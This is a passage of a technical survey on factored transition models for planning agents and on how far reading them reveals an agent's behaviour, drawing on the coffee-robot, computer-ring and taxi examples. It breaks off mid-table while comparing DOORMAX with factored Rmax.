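# Factored world models for inspectable learning agents: compact transition models and their limits

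## What a factored transition model is and what it means to inspect one

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, and a planning agent chooses them by first predicting their results. It makes these predictions with a world model, which can be a table of probabilities, a graph, a program or a neural network. A factored world model describes the world through separate variables, such as "it is raining" or "the robot is wet". For each action, it records the few variables that each variable's new value depends on. Planning researchers developed the idea in the late 1980s and the 1990s, mainly because a model that lists every possible situation separately soon grows too large to store or fill in. A factored model's compactness also makes it a candidate for inspection. If people recognise the variables, and each depends on only two or three others, a person might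 be able to read what an agent predicts its actions will do before it acts. The example of a small robot that fetches coffee shows how such a model works and how reading it can go wrong.

### The decision problem

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each state, and a probability P(s'|s,a) that the world will be in state s' after the agent takes action a in state s. These probabilities make up the transition model, and for each state and action they sum to one over the possible next states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the present state must include anything from the past that still matters. The simplest version also assumes that the agent can see the new state after each action.

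A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and a value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. Rewards further off count for less: a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. The value function V of the best policy then satisfies

V(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a of [ Σ over s' of P(s'|s,a) · V(s') ].

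The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state under the best available action. The transition model supplies the probabilities used to compute that expectation, so a wrong prediction can lead the agent to choose the wrong action.

In *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, Dearden and Boutilier use the example of a robot that fetches coffee for a user from a shop across the street. Six yes/no variables describe its world, giving 2^6 = 64 possible states: whether the robot is in the office (otherwise it is at the shop), whether the robot has coffee, whether the user has coffee, whether it is raining, whether the robot has the umbrella, and whether the robot is wet. The robot can move to the other location, buy coffee, deliver coffee, or get the umbrella, and any of these actions can fail. The reward at each step is 0.8 if the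 user has coffee, plus 0.2 if the robot is dry.

### One action as a graph and some small tables

Written out in full, the transition model for one action is a table with 64 rows and 64 columns. The factored form replaces the table with a product,

P(s'|s,a) = Π over i of P(x_i' | parents of x_i', a),

where x_i' is the value of variable i after the action and its parents are the present variables on which it directly depends. A dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) is the picture that goes with the product. It has the six variables as they are now in one column, the same six as they will be one step later in a second column, and an arrow from each parent to the variable it bears on. Each action gets its own network. An MDP in this form is a factored MDP.

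In the network for the robot's Move action, "in the office" afterwards has one parent, "in the office" now. Three arrows run into "wet" afterwards, from "wet", "raining" and "has the umbrella". The other four variables each have a single arrow from their own earlier value, because moving does not change them. Behind every variable in the second column stands a conditional probability table, with one row for each combination of its parents' values. This is the one for "wet":

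| Wet now | Raining | Has umbrella | Probability of being wet after Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1.0 |
| yes | yes | no | 1.0 |
| yes | no | yes | 1.0 |
| yes | no | no | 1.0 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.0 |
| no | yes | no | 0.9 |
| no | no | yes | 0.0 |
| no | no | no | 0.0 |

The top four rows mean that moving never dries the robot. None of the other three actions affects "wet" either, so a robot that gets wet stays wet. Someone who has never heard of an MDP could read those rows and object, which is what we hope for from a readable model.

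Suppose a robot is in the office, dry and without the umbrella, and it is raining outside. The location table gives a probability of 0.9 that one Move takes it to the shop, and the table above gives 0.9 that it gets wet. The other four variables each stay unchanged with probability 1.0, so the probability that the robot ends up at the shop and wet, with everything else as before, is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Dearden and Boutilier's expanded list of outcomes has the same figure, along with 0.09 for arriving dry, 0.09 for getting wet without leaving the office, and 0.01 for no change.

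The third outcome is odd because a robot that fails to leave the office is as likely to get wet as one that crosses the street. That is reasonable if a failed move means the robot set out and turned back, but wrong if its wheels never turned. The probabilities are equal because the product form treats the next values as independent of one another given the present state.

The independence assumption fails for the delivery action. When the robot is in the office with coffee and the user has none, delivery succeeds with probability 0.8, leaving the user with the coffee and the robot without it. The robot spills the coffee with probability 0.1 and keeps it with probability 0.1. After the action, then, the user has coffee with probability 0.8 and the robot has coffee with probability 0.1. Treating these as independent and multiplying them gives a probability of 0.08 that both have coffee, although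 there is only one cup. The same method gives a successful delivery a probability of 0.72 instead of 0.8, and a spill 0.18 instead of 0.1.

Adding an arrow between two variables in the second column fixes this. In the coffee-delivery case, the arrow makes the user's table depend on whether the robot still holds the cup. If it does, the probability that the user has coffee is 0; if it does not, the probability is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Multiplying along the arrow gives back the original 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) illustrate the same remedy with a robot that also carries mail and has an even chance of losing the mail whenever it loses its coffee. The model stays small, but planning with it becomes harder. An early algorithm for planning directly on factored models could not handle linked effects, and *Correlated Action Effects in Decision Theoretic Regression* introduced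 a more complicated operation for them.

The two-step network goes back to *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation* (1989), in which Dean and Kanazawa sought to represent both what causes what and how facts tend to persist over time in one probabilistic network. During the 1990s, Craig Boutilier and his co-authors brought such networks into the theory of MDPs. *Exploiting Structure in Policy Construction*, by Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt, gave an algorithm that finds the best policy without going through the states one by one. In all of this work, people wrote the networks by hand rather than learning the arrows from experience, which is a separate problem.

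### Counting the numbers

The full table for one of the robot's actions has 64 rows. Each row sums to one, so 63 of its entries are free and the table needs 64 × 63 = 4,032 numbers. In the factored form, a yes/no variable needs one number, the probability of "yes", for each combination of its parents' values. With six variables and at most three parents each, an action needs at most 6 × 2^3 = 48 numbers. Move needs only 18, eight for "wet" and two for each of the other five variables.

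| Yes/no variables | Full table | Product form, every variable a parent | Product form, at most three parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4,032 | 384 | 48 |
| 20 | about 1.1 × 10^12 | about 21 million | 160 |

The middle column separates two reductions in size that are easy to confuse. Treating the next values as independent given the present state removes most of the numbers, even when every next value depends on every present variable. The rest of the reduction comes from having few parents, and a model with few parents per variable is called sparse. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, in *Planning Under Uncertainty*, give the general rule that M yes/no variables with at most L parents each need on the order of M × 2^L numbers. The total grows in proportion to the number of variables but doubles each time L rises by one. A single variable with twenty parents needs about a million numbers.

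Variables with more than two values follow the same pattern. In their 1999 survey, Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot with five possible locations, five degrees of tidiness in the lab and four yes/no variables, which makes 400 states. Counting every entry, free or not, the full table for the robot's action of moving counterclockwise has 160,000 entries and the factored one has 66. They point out that this is a best case, because each variable depends only on its own previous value.

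A compact model, one that needs far fewer numbers than a table over all states, can still be tedious to read. Five of the six tables for Move have two rows each, and four of those five record only that a variable stays the same. Rules in the style of the planning language STRIPS omit unchanged variables and list an action's joint outcomes under each condition. This notation suits delivery well, because it lists the three outcomes together with their probabilities and the reader doesn't have to reason about an extra arrow. Independent effects make the rules long, however, because each combination needs its own line. One rule for coffee delivery in the 1999 survey has eight outcomes because mail may arrive and new requests may come in at the same moment. Dearden and Boutilier avoided this for their robot by splitting an action's rules into independent groups, one for where the robot ends up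 and another for whether it gets wet.

### Trees and decision diagrams

The table for "wet" has eight rows but only three different probabilities. A decision tree removes the repetition by splitting the cases in a sensible order. If the robot is already wet, the probability is 1.0. If it is dry and it isn't raining, the probability is 0. If it is dry and it is raining, the probability is 0 with the umbrella and 0.9 without it. The tree has four endpoints instead of eight rows, and it reads much like an explanation a person would give aloud.

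The tree is shorter because a parent can matter in some circumstances and not in others. Rain and umbrella affect whether a dry robot will be wet after the move, but they make no difference if the robot is already wet. Researchers call this context-specific independence. The graph alone cannot show it, because it must include an arrow from every parent that matters in at least one state. A related term for models in general is local sparsity, which means that a variable has few parents in any given state, though those parents may differ between states.

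Larger tables allow greater savings. In the larger office robot example, the table that predicts whether a coffee request will be open after a delivery attempt has twenty rows, which Boutilier and colleagues reduce to three cases. If the robot is in the office with coffee, a request usually goes away. Otherwise, an open request stays open, and if there was none, a new one appears with probability 0.2.

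A tree still contains repetition when two branches end in the same way, as the two zeros in the example do. A decision diagram merges identical parts, so several routes lead to one shared node. Hoey, St. Aubin and colleagues (1999) built a planning algorithm on such diagrams, tried it on MDPs with up to 63 million states, and reported value functions with up to thirty times fewer nodes than the equivalent trees. That figure measures storage for value functions. Merging can make a diagram harder for a person to read, because a branch of a tree spells out one complete set of circumstances, while a shared node belongs to several and the reader has to trace each route back.

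A small transition model also doesn't guarantee a small policy. *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations* (Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt, 2000) showed large savings from planning on trees for some types of problem and identified others where the method does poorly. The coffee robot is a favorable case, because its best policy covers 64 states but fits in a table of five rows and three columns.

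### Four checks

Inspecting a transition model means using it to find out what the agent expects its actions to do. This depends on four checks, and the coffee robot can fail any one of them while passing the rest. A person must know what the variables stand for (meaning), the predictions must be right (accuracy), people must be able to compute and read effects many steps ahead (reach), and the agent must use this model to choose its actions (use).

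Suppose the variable labelled "the user has coffee" takes its value from a sensor that detects when the cup has left the robot's gripper, so a spill counts as a delivery. The model may predict the sensor's reading perfectly, with a probability of 0.9 for a delivery attempt in the office, and the robot may plan faithfully with the model. A person reading the model will still be mistaken about what the robot is trying to bring about. Calling the variables X1 to X6 would do less harm, in a way, because the reader would at least know that something is missing. Hand-written models mostly avoid this problem because people chose their variables, but it becomes serious when a system learns its own.

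Two of the predictions above were wrong, the robot that gets soaked without leaving the office and the cup that is in two places. Both errors come from the independence assumption that makes the model small, and a careful reader could find either by working through a single action. Other errors can't be found by reading the model. If the true chance of getting wet in the rain is 0.3, a table that lists 0.9 looks as sensible as a correct one, and the error can be found only by checking the table against a record of actual trips. Readability helps here mostly by giving the tester a definite number to test.

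The same dry robot can illustrate reach. It starts in the office on a rainy day, with no coffee anywhere and no umbrella, and follows a fixed plan: get the umbrella, move, buy coffee, move back, deliver. The user ends up with coffee only if both moves, the purchase and the delivery succeed, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.52. The robot ends up wet only if it fails to get the umbrella at the start, and the probability of this outcome is just under 0.10. Neither figure appears in any table, so someone who had read every table correctly might still be surprised that such a reasonable plan works only about half the time.

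With 64 states, a computer can produce such answers immediately, for this plan or for a policy that tries again after each failure. Sixty variables give more than 10^18 states. Each table could be as short as before, but over several steps variables with no arrow between them come to depend on one another, and an exact forecast may have to track all their combinations. The robot could still use the model to act, by looking two or three steps ahead and roughly estimating the value of what comes after, but a person could not tell from the tables where twenty steps would lead.

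The use check is the easiest to forget, because nothing in the model itself shows whether it holds. Dearden and Boutilier's method shows one natural way it can fail. To save computation, the method drops the variables that matter least to the reward, finds the best policy for the smaller problem, and runs that policy in the full one, with a bound on how much value this can lose. Suppose the reduced model keeps only the three variables that bear on coffee, leaving out rain, umbrella and wetness. A robot following the resulting policy sets off for the shop whenever it is in the office and needs coffee. Under the full model, with a discount factor of 0.95, the best policy for a dry robot in the office with rain outside, no umbrella and no coffee anywhere is to get the umbrella first, which is worth 15.66. Setting off at once is worth only about 12.6, by the same published values, even if the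 robot acts perfectly from then on.

Even if every name in the full model were clear and every probability right, a person who read it would therefore expect the robot to fetch the umbrella, but the robot would go out into the rain without it. Changing the model might reveal this mismatch, though more reading would not. If we set the chance of getting wet to zero in the full model, a robot that plans with that model stops fetching the umbrella, while a robot that plans with the reduced model behaves as before.

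## A network of computers: predicting many steps ahead from a one-step model

The coffee robot's world has only 64 states, so a computer can work out any forecast for it exactly. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2003) uses a problem that can be made as large as we like while its one-step model stays just as easy to read. A system administrator looks after m computers in a ring. Each computer is either up or down, and one that goes down makes the next one in the ring more likely to fail. At every step the administrator earns money for each computer that is up, and can either reboot one computer or do nothing. The problem therefore has m + 1 actions and 2^m states.

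In the dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) for this problem, each machine's next state has two parents, the machine itself and its predecessor in the ring. The same four rows serve for every machine that the administrator leaves alone:

| Machine now | Predecessor now | Probability that the machine is up next |
|---|---|---|
| up | up | 0.95 |
| up | down | 0.475 |
| down | up | 0.0475 |
| down | down | 0.0238 |

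A machine that the administrator reboots is up at the next step with probability 1. This rule completes the transition model, whether the network has four machines or forty. Assuming the probabilities are right, it is still difficult to check how much a person who understands one step knows about the twentieth.

### How dependence spreads round the ring

After one step, the state of machine 5 depends on where machines 4 and 5 started. Machine 4 depends on machine 3, so after two steps machine 5 depends on the starting states of machines 3, 4 and 5. After t steps it depends on the starting states of t + 1 machines, until it depends on the whole ring. A table that predicts one machine ten steps ahead therefore needs 2^11 = 2,048 rows, and on a ring of twenty machines a table for nineteen steps needs over a million. All of these rows follow from the four above, but nobody could work them out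 by inspection.

The machines also come to depend on one another. A ring of three machines, all initially up, can illustrate this with simpler numbers and no reboots. At each step, a machine that is up stays up with probability 0.9 if its predecessor is up and 0.5 if its predecessor is down. A machine that is down stays down. After one step, each machine is up with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A machine that is still up then has a predecessor that is up with probability 0.9, so it survives the second step with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. Each machine is therefore up after two steps with probability 0.9 × 0.86 = 0.774.

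Machine 1 and its successor, machine 2, both survive the first step with probability 0.81. If they do, machine 2's predecessor is certainly up, so machine 2 survives the second step with probability 0.9, while machine 1, which depends on machine 3, survives with probability 0.86. The chance that both are up after two steps is therefore 0.81 × 0.9 × 0.86, or about 0.627. Multiplying their separate forecasts gives 0.774², or about 0.599, which is too low because it ignores that whether machine 1 survives the first step affects both machines in the second.

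The mistake is worse for rarer events. The probability that all three machines are down after two steps is 0.027, but multiplying their separate probabilities of being down gives 0.012. This understates the risk of a total outage by more than half, even though the forecast for each machine is correct.

Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, show the same effect in a small DBN with few arrows, where every variable depends on every other by the third time step. They argue that this is normal and that only systems made of completely separate parts avoid it. An exact forecast must then keep a probability for every possible state of the system (a belief state), and a ring of m machines has 2^m possible states.

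### What an exact forecast costs

Variable elimination is the standard way to compute a forecast more efficiently than by listing every state. It removes variables one at a time, and for each one it builds a table over only the other variables directly linked to it. In an example from Guestrin and colleagues, four yes/no variables form a ring and each neighbouring pair contributes a number to a total. Finding the largest total takes 63 arithmetic operations by brute force and 23 by variable elimination.

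The computing time depends on the largest table that appears along the way. Treewidth is the number of variables in that table under the best possible order of elimination, and finding the best order is itself a hard problem. With d variables of at most c values each and treewidth w, the calculation takes on the order of d × c^w operations. A ring of machines at a single moment has treewidth 2 however many machines it contains, so calculations within one time step stay fast. A forecast over many steps has to carry along either all the machines at one moment or the entire histories of a few of them, so its treewidth grows with the number of machines or the number of steps, whichever is smaller. For twenty yes/no variables, the calculation takes about 80 operations at treewidth 2 and about 10 million at treewidth 19, the highest possible.

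Faster hardware raises this limit but doesn't remove it. *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, by Briglia, Mariani and colleagues (October 2026), keeps the graph of an ordinary Bayesian network but allows a learned module, such as a small neural network, to replace each table. A module accepts thousands of combinations of parent values at once, and a graphics processor can evaluate many variables together. On networks of 50 variables, one of the paper's approximate methods was 456 times faster per question in batches of 1,024 than one at a time. Exact elimination was only four times faster with batching. On large networks, exact elimination still took only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per question, compared with tens of seconds for a standard library on an ordinary processor. At 10,000 variables, though, it needed more than the available 12 gigabytes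 of memory on two of five test networks.

Neural modules can also represent continuous quantities whose distributions have several peaks, whereas the usual linear-Gaussian form allows only one. On such quantities, a neural module had between a third and 60% of the linear-Gaussian form's error. The batching would suit an agent that compares many candidate plans, but Briglia and colleagues have not yet tried the networks in an agent that makes decisions. They also assume that someone supplies the correct graph. A person inspecting such a network can still follow the arrows, but a neural module has no table rows to read. For a machine in the ring, testing four cases would recover the table. This doesn't work for a module with continuous parents, because its possible cases can't all be listed.

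### Dropping the links after every step

Boyen and Koller approximate the belief state instead of tracking it exactly. They divide the variables into clusters and represent the belief as a product of one small distribution per cluster, as if the clusters were independent. At each step they pass this product through the true transition model, which creates dependencies between clusters. They then keep only each cluster's own distribution, discarding those dependencies before the next step.

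In the three-machine ring, with each machine as its own cluster, the method goes wrong from the third step:

| Step | Exact probability that a given machine is up | With links dropped after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| 3 | 0.638 | 0.627 |
| 5 | 0.395 | 0.324 |
| 7 | 0.227 | 0.118 |
| 10 | 0.093 | 0.018 |

The approximation is too pessimistic because a machine that is still up tends to have a predecessor that is still up, and dropping the links discards this correlation. The gap reaches about 0.11 at step seven and then closes, because every machine eventually goes down in both columns.

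Boyen and Koller proved that errors of this kind cannot build up without limit. They measure the distance between the true belief p and the approximate belief q by relative entropy, the sum over states of p · ln(p/q). Random transitions bring any two beliefs closer together, because even from different starting points the system has some chance of ending up in the same place. The mixing rate γ (not the discount factor here) is the smallest such overlap between the next-step distributions of any two starting states, and each step multiplies the old distance by at most 1 − γ. If every projection adds an error of at most ε, the expected total is at most

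ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ.

A large system treated as one block has a tiny mixing rate. In the three-machine ring, the all-up and all-down states overlap only in the 0.001 chance that all three machines fail together, and each extra machine divides that chance by ten. Boyen and Koller therefore proved a second bound for beliefs in product form, which uses the mixing rates of the clusters instead. If each cluster depends on at most r clusters and influences at most q, counting itself, the rate for the whole system is at least (γ/r)^q, where γ is now the smallest mixing rate of any cluster. For single machines in the ring, γ is 0.1 and r and q are both 2, which gives 0.0025 however many machines there are. The total error is then at most 400 times the error of a single projection. This bound holds for a ring of any length, but it is far too loose to show whether a particular forecast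 is good.

In practice, the method did much better than its theoretical bound on a model of freeway traffic whose ten linked variables fall into two weakly connected groups of five. With those groups as clusters, it took 0.11 seconds per step instead of 1.72, and its error, measured as relative entropy, averaged about 0.0006 over eight runs. The bound allowed 25 million times the error of one projection. When Boyen and Koller chose three clusters without regard to the arrows, the average error rose to 0.13. The small tables look equally tidy either way, so an inspector would want to know how the clusters were chosen before relying on the tables.

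The same argument covers forecasts of a plan or policy, as long as each action's effects are random enough. The coffee robot doesn't meet this condition, because moving leaves four of its variables unchanged with probability 1. Two states that differ in one of those variables can't lead to the same next state when the robot moves, so the mixing rate is zero and the argument gives no bound.

### Why a simple model can have a complicated value function

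Forecasts show what will follow an action. To see why an agent prefers one action to another, we also need its value function, which can be complex even when the model is simple. In *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2000), Koller and Parr warn that factored transitions and rewards usually do not produce a structured value function. The value of a state comes to depend on every variable that influences the reward, even indirectly.

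In the three-machine ring, the reward at each step is a sum of separate terms for each machine, but the expected total reward over time is not. Suppose that nobody reboots anything, each working machine earns 1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. The expected total reward is then 1.82 starting with one machine up, 4.74 with two and 11.86 with all three. The first machine adds 1.82 and the third adds about 7.1, because each working machine also helps keep the next one running.

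Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) give a more extreme case in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The state is a string of n bits, each action flips two chosen bits, and the only reward is for reaching all zeros. The model is almost as sparse as possible, because each bit's next value depends only on that bit and the action. Flipping two different bits never changes whether the number of ones is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward only from states with an even number of ones. Changing any single bit of such a state makes the reward unreachable. Zhu and colleagues use a classical theorem to show that circuits of fixed depth need exponential size to compute the value function, while the transitions and rewards need only small ones.

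That result applies only to a restricted kind of circuit, and a person can state the rule in a sentence by saying to count the ones. A function can therefore be large in a given notation and still be easy for a reader to understand. The model is also not always simpler than the value function or the policy. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of an MDP with very complicated transitions but no rewards, where the value function is trivial and every policy is optimal.

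### A weighted sum of small functions

Koller and Parr's answer is that a value function without exact structure may still be close to one that has it. In *Computing Factored Value Functions for Policies in Structured MDPs* (1999) they approximate it by a sum of functions that each look at only a few variables. For the ring, a natural choice is

V(s) ≈ w_0 + Σ over i of w_i · h_i(s),

where h_i is 1 if machine i is up and 0 otherwise, and the weights w_i are numbers that the planner has to find.

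With this form, one step of planning needs no approximation. The planner computes the expected value of the next state, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the terms depend on one another. The expectation of h_i is the probability that machine i is up next, which is one entry in its four-row table. The planner can therefore ignore the links that made forecasting difficult, and it need not list the 2^m states.

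The result of that step is a sum of functions that each depend on two machines, and after another step each would depend on three. To stop this growth, the planner fits a new sum of the original one-machine functions to the result and repeats the step from there. Only this fitting is approximate. For the three-machine ring with no reboots, the sum of one-machine functions with the smallest maximum error is about −1.59 plus 3.95 for each machine that is up. It is wrong by up to 1.59, and it gives a negative value when every machine is down, although no reward is negative. Adding one function for each neighbouring pair cuts the largest error to about 0.39, but there are then more weights to read.

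A sum of this kind also gives a policy a person can read. Koller and Parr showed that when each action changes only a few variables, the best action by one-step lookahead follows from an ordered list of rules. Each rule has a condition, an action, and the bonus that the action earns over doing nothing, and the agent takes the action from the first rule whose condition holds. The ring needs four rules per machine, so twenty machines need 80 rules, compared with more than a million states. If all the weights are equal and positive, the top rules in Guestrin and colleagues' version reboot machines that are down and have a predecessor that is also down. The next rules reboot machines that are down but have a working predecessor. These rank lower because such machines are slightly more likely to recover without a reboot, with probability 0.0475 rather than 0.0238.

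A reader can follow all of that, but it concerns only the next step. The planner's information about later steps is in the weights of its value function, and a bad fit can produce bad weights even from a perfect model. Koller and Parr give an example with four positions in a row and rewards in the middle two. The agent can try to move left or right, succeeding with probability 0.9, and the best policy is to head for the middle. They start from the policy of always going right and fit a parabola to its value, weighting each position by how often the policy visits it. The rightmost position gets 89% of the weight and the leftmost about 0.1%. The fitted curve then ranks the leftmost position above its neighbour, so the planner switches to always going left. By symmetry, the next round switches it back, and it alternates between these two bad policies forever. If the four positions are weighted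 equally, the planner finds the best policy after two rounds. In the failing version, the transition model is correct and the agent plans with it, but reading the model would not explain why the agent keeps walking left.

The planner can detect such trouble by comparing each state's fitted value with the value from one exact step of lookahead, using variable elimination to find the largest discrepancy. If that discrepancy is ε and the discount factor is γ, the resulting policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) compared with the best one. With a discount factor of 0.95 the multiplier is 40, so the bound is often loose, but the calculation also identifies the state where the discrepancy is largest. An inspector can start with that state, even in problems like those of Guestrin and colleagues, who ran their planners on more than 10^40 states.

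### Small models with no small optimal policy

*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) showed that some factored models have no compact optimal policy. Earlier results had shown that finding an optimal policy from a factored model is hard, but they left open whether a compact one always exists, because a problem can be hard to solve and still have a short answer. For example, it is hard to color a map-like graph with three colors, but if a coloring exists, it can be written down as a short list of colors.

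Their theorem assumes that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. PSPACE contains the yes/no problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. P/poly contains those that circuits of polynomial size can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length. If the assumption holds, there is a family of factored MDPs in which each variable has a bounded number of parents and the reward is a linear function of the state, but no circuit of polynomial size computes an optimal policy for every member. For any two polynomials p and q, there are even infinitely many sizes n at which no circuit of size p(n) computes a policy that earns more than 1/q(n) of the best possible reward.

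The proof turns a conversation into an MDP. Every problem in PSPACE has a protocol in which a verifier with limited computing power sends random challenges to a prover with unlimited computing power, then accepts or rejects. The state variables are the bits of the verifier's memory. Each bit's next value depends on only a few nearby bits, as in any simple computer, so the DBN is sparse. The agent plays the prover, its actions are the bits it sends, and it is rewarded only when the verifier accepts. An optimal policy is therefore a perfect prover. If a small circuit could act as that prover, we could connect it to the verifier, run the conversation several times, and solve the original problem with a small circuit, which contradicts the assumption.

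Even if a person could read every table in such a model correctly, no rule list, decision tree or neural network of manageable size would give the best action in every state. The agent could search at each decision instead. The search program may be short, but it might need an exponential number of steps, and anyone checking its choice would have to repeat much of the work. A small fixed policy would run quickly, but its choices would sometimes be far from the best, and the model would only partly explain them, because they would also depend on the approximation.

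Allender and colleagues built their family to be hard, and their proof gives no reason to think that computer rings or coffee robots are like it. The proof does show that a small, readable transition model doesn't guarantee a short explanation of the agent's behavior as a whole. A person can still use the model to ask about one decision. If the administrator's software reboots machine 3 and not machine 5, the person can forecast the result of each choice, and comparing the two forecasts may explain that reboot without a description of the whole policy.

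## The taxi task: learning which variables each action affects

People wrote every arrow and probability in the models of the coffee robot and the ring of computers, but an agent in an unfamiliar world has to learn its model from the results of its own actions. A common test for this is the taxi task, which Dietterich introduced in 2000. A taxi on a 5 × 5 grid collects a passenger from one of four marked cells and takes them to a destination, which is also one of the four. It can move north, south, east or west, pick up the passenger, or drop them off. The taxi has 25 possible positions, the passenger has five possible locations (the four marked cells and the taxi), and there are four possible destinations, which gives 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. Every action is deterministic, and a move takes the taxi one cell unless a wall blocks it.

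A correct factored model of this world is small. Moving north changes only the taxi's row, and the new row depends only on the old one. This is because the inner walls all run north to south, so the move fails only in the top row. Moving east is more complicated, because whether a wall blocks the taxi depends on both its row and its column.

### When a person supplies the arrows

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Kearns and Koller, 1999) assumes that the agent knows the graph but not the probabilities in its tables. Its algorithm, DBN-E3 (E3 stands for "explicit explore or exploit"), estimates them by counting. For moving north, the table that predicts the taxi's row has five entries, one for each row the taxi can start from. Each entry covers a hundred states, because there are five possible columns for the taxi, five possibilities for the passenger and four for the destination.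 A move north from any of these states counts toward the same entry.

The amount of data needed grows with the number of parents, not the number of states. If we add a traffic light that is red or green but doesn't affect the taxi, the number of states doubles to 1,000, but the table for moving north still has five entries. If the taxi obeys the light, the table has ten entries, and the agent has to try each often enough to learn what happens.

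DBN-E3 treats an entry as known once its count passes a threshold. While the current state has unknown entries, the agent learns by trying actions there. Once it knows them all, it has to go elsewhere to learn more, so it makes two plans. Both use a version of the model in which any unknown transition sends a variable to an extra value, where the variable stays permanently. One plan collects as much reward as possible within the known part of the world, and the other tries to reach an unknown transition quickly. Kearns and Koller proved that at least one of these plans always works, because either the known part already allows nearly the best reward or the agent has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown transition within a fixed number of steps.

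The number of actions this takes is polynomial in the number of table entries, but it can still be enormous. In the paper's proof, the number of tries per entry grows as (T² · n · v · R / ε)⁴, where T is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, n the number of variables, v the most values any variable has, R the largest reward, and ε the acceptable loss. With T = 20, four variables of up to five values, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 4 × 10^19 tries per entry, leaving out constants. The paper has no experiments, and its theorem is useful for showing how the need for data scales, not for predicting how many trips a taxi needs.

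DBN-E3 also assumes access to a planner, although planning with a factored model can be very hard. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014) gave the first near-optimal bounds on regret, the reward an agent loses while it learns, but its two algorithms still need an approximate planner. Deng, Devic and Juba (2021) removed this assumption and proved that the whole process can run in polynomial time. But their result requires the value function to be exactly a weighted sum of the kind Koller and Parr used as an approximation.

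### Optimism and learning the arrows

A later algorithm, factored Rmax, needs only one plan. It assumes that any transition it can't yet predict leads to an imaginary state with the highest possible reward. The agent therefore heads for whatever it knows least about, and either finds a good reward or fills in an entry. In *Efficient exploration and learning of structure in factored-state MDPs*, Diuk, Littman and Strehl describe the guarantee that such algorithms share: with high probability, the agent acts near-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps. Those steps can occur at any time, so a long run of good behavior doesn't prove that learning is over.

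Optimism also makes the model harder to inspect. A half-trained taxi may drive to a far corner because its planning model assigns the maximum reward to an action the taxi has not tried there. Someone who read that model as a record of experience would mistake the assumed reward for an observed one. The algorithm tracks which entries are known, so its designers can and should display the unknown ones separately.

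In *Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs*, Strehl, Diuk and Littman (2007) dropped the assumption that the graph is given. Their method learns the arrows during reinforcement learning, and they proved that it is efficient when combined with factored Rmax. It tests for an arrow by comparing cases. If moving north from the second row works equally often under red and green lights, and the same is true in the other rows, the light needs no arrow. The number of variables matters again, because any of them might be a parent, but it matters much less than the number of states. Thirty yes/no variables give over a billion states but only 4,060 possible sets of three parents.

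Even so, learning the arrows can take a lot of experience. Jonsson and Barto (2007), in *Active Learning of Dynamic Bayesian Networks in Markov Decision Processes*, grow a decision tree for each variable and action. They begin with a small tree and split a branch on another variable if that raises the score

log-likelihood − λ · (number of parameters / 2) · ln(number of observations).

The log-likelihood measures how well the tree fits the data, and the other term penalizes the tree's size. The correct taxi model needs 21 splits. With the standard penalty, λ = 1, the algorithm missed many of them, but with λ = 0.1 it found them all, in runs of about 1.2 million actions. In a factory vehicle task with 75,000 states, where the correct model needs 162 splits, the learned trees were still far from correct after 200 million actions.

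Jonsson and Barto could tune λ because they knew the true model, but an agent in an unknown world has no true model to tune it against. An arrow missing from a learned graph may therefore mean that there is no effect, that the penalty was too strict, or that there was too little data.

### Rules about objects

Even with the right arrows, an agent that uses a table for moving east has to learn about each wall separately. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) describes the world as objects that belong to classes, such as taxi, passenger and wall, and defines the effects of actions in terms of relations between classes. For example, moving east adds one to the taxi's column if no wall touches the taxi on its east side. This rule applies to every wall in the grid, including walls the taxi has never encountered.

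Their algorithm, DOORMAX, learns such rules by comparing examples. It describes each state by seven yes/no facts: whether there is a wall to the north, south, east and west, whether the taxi is on the passenger's cell, whether it is on the destination, and whether the passenger is aboard. Suppose the taxi moves east from a state described as 1001001, with walls to the north and west and the passenger aboard, and its column changes from 2 to 3. It moves east again from 1000001 and its column changes from 3 to 4. DOORMAX keeps the digits that agree and replaces the one that differs with a wildcard, giving 100\*001, so the rule applies with or without a wall to the west. It also considers two kinds of effect, adding a number and setting a fixed value. "Add 1" fits both moves, while "set to 3" and "set to 4" contradict each other.

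Each mismatch turns at least one digit into a wildcard, so the agent needs few corrections. With seven facts, two kinds of effect and one possible effect of each kind, the paper's bound allows at most about 19 corrections for one action and one attribute. The bound counts only moves that change something, and in the worst case the agent may make exponentially many failed attempts before it sees an effect. When no rule matches, the algorithm returns "don't know" instead of guessing, which is what an inspector would want.

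Diuk and colleagues compared DOORMAX with factored Rmax on the original grid and on a 10 × 10 grid with eight marked cells. They counted the steps each agent took to learn the best policy for six test starting points, averaged over 100 runs:

| | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Growth |
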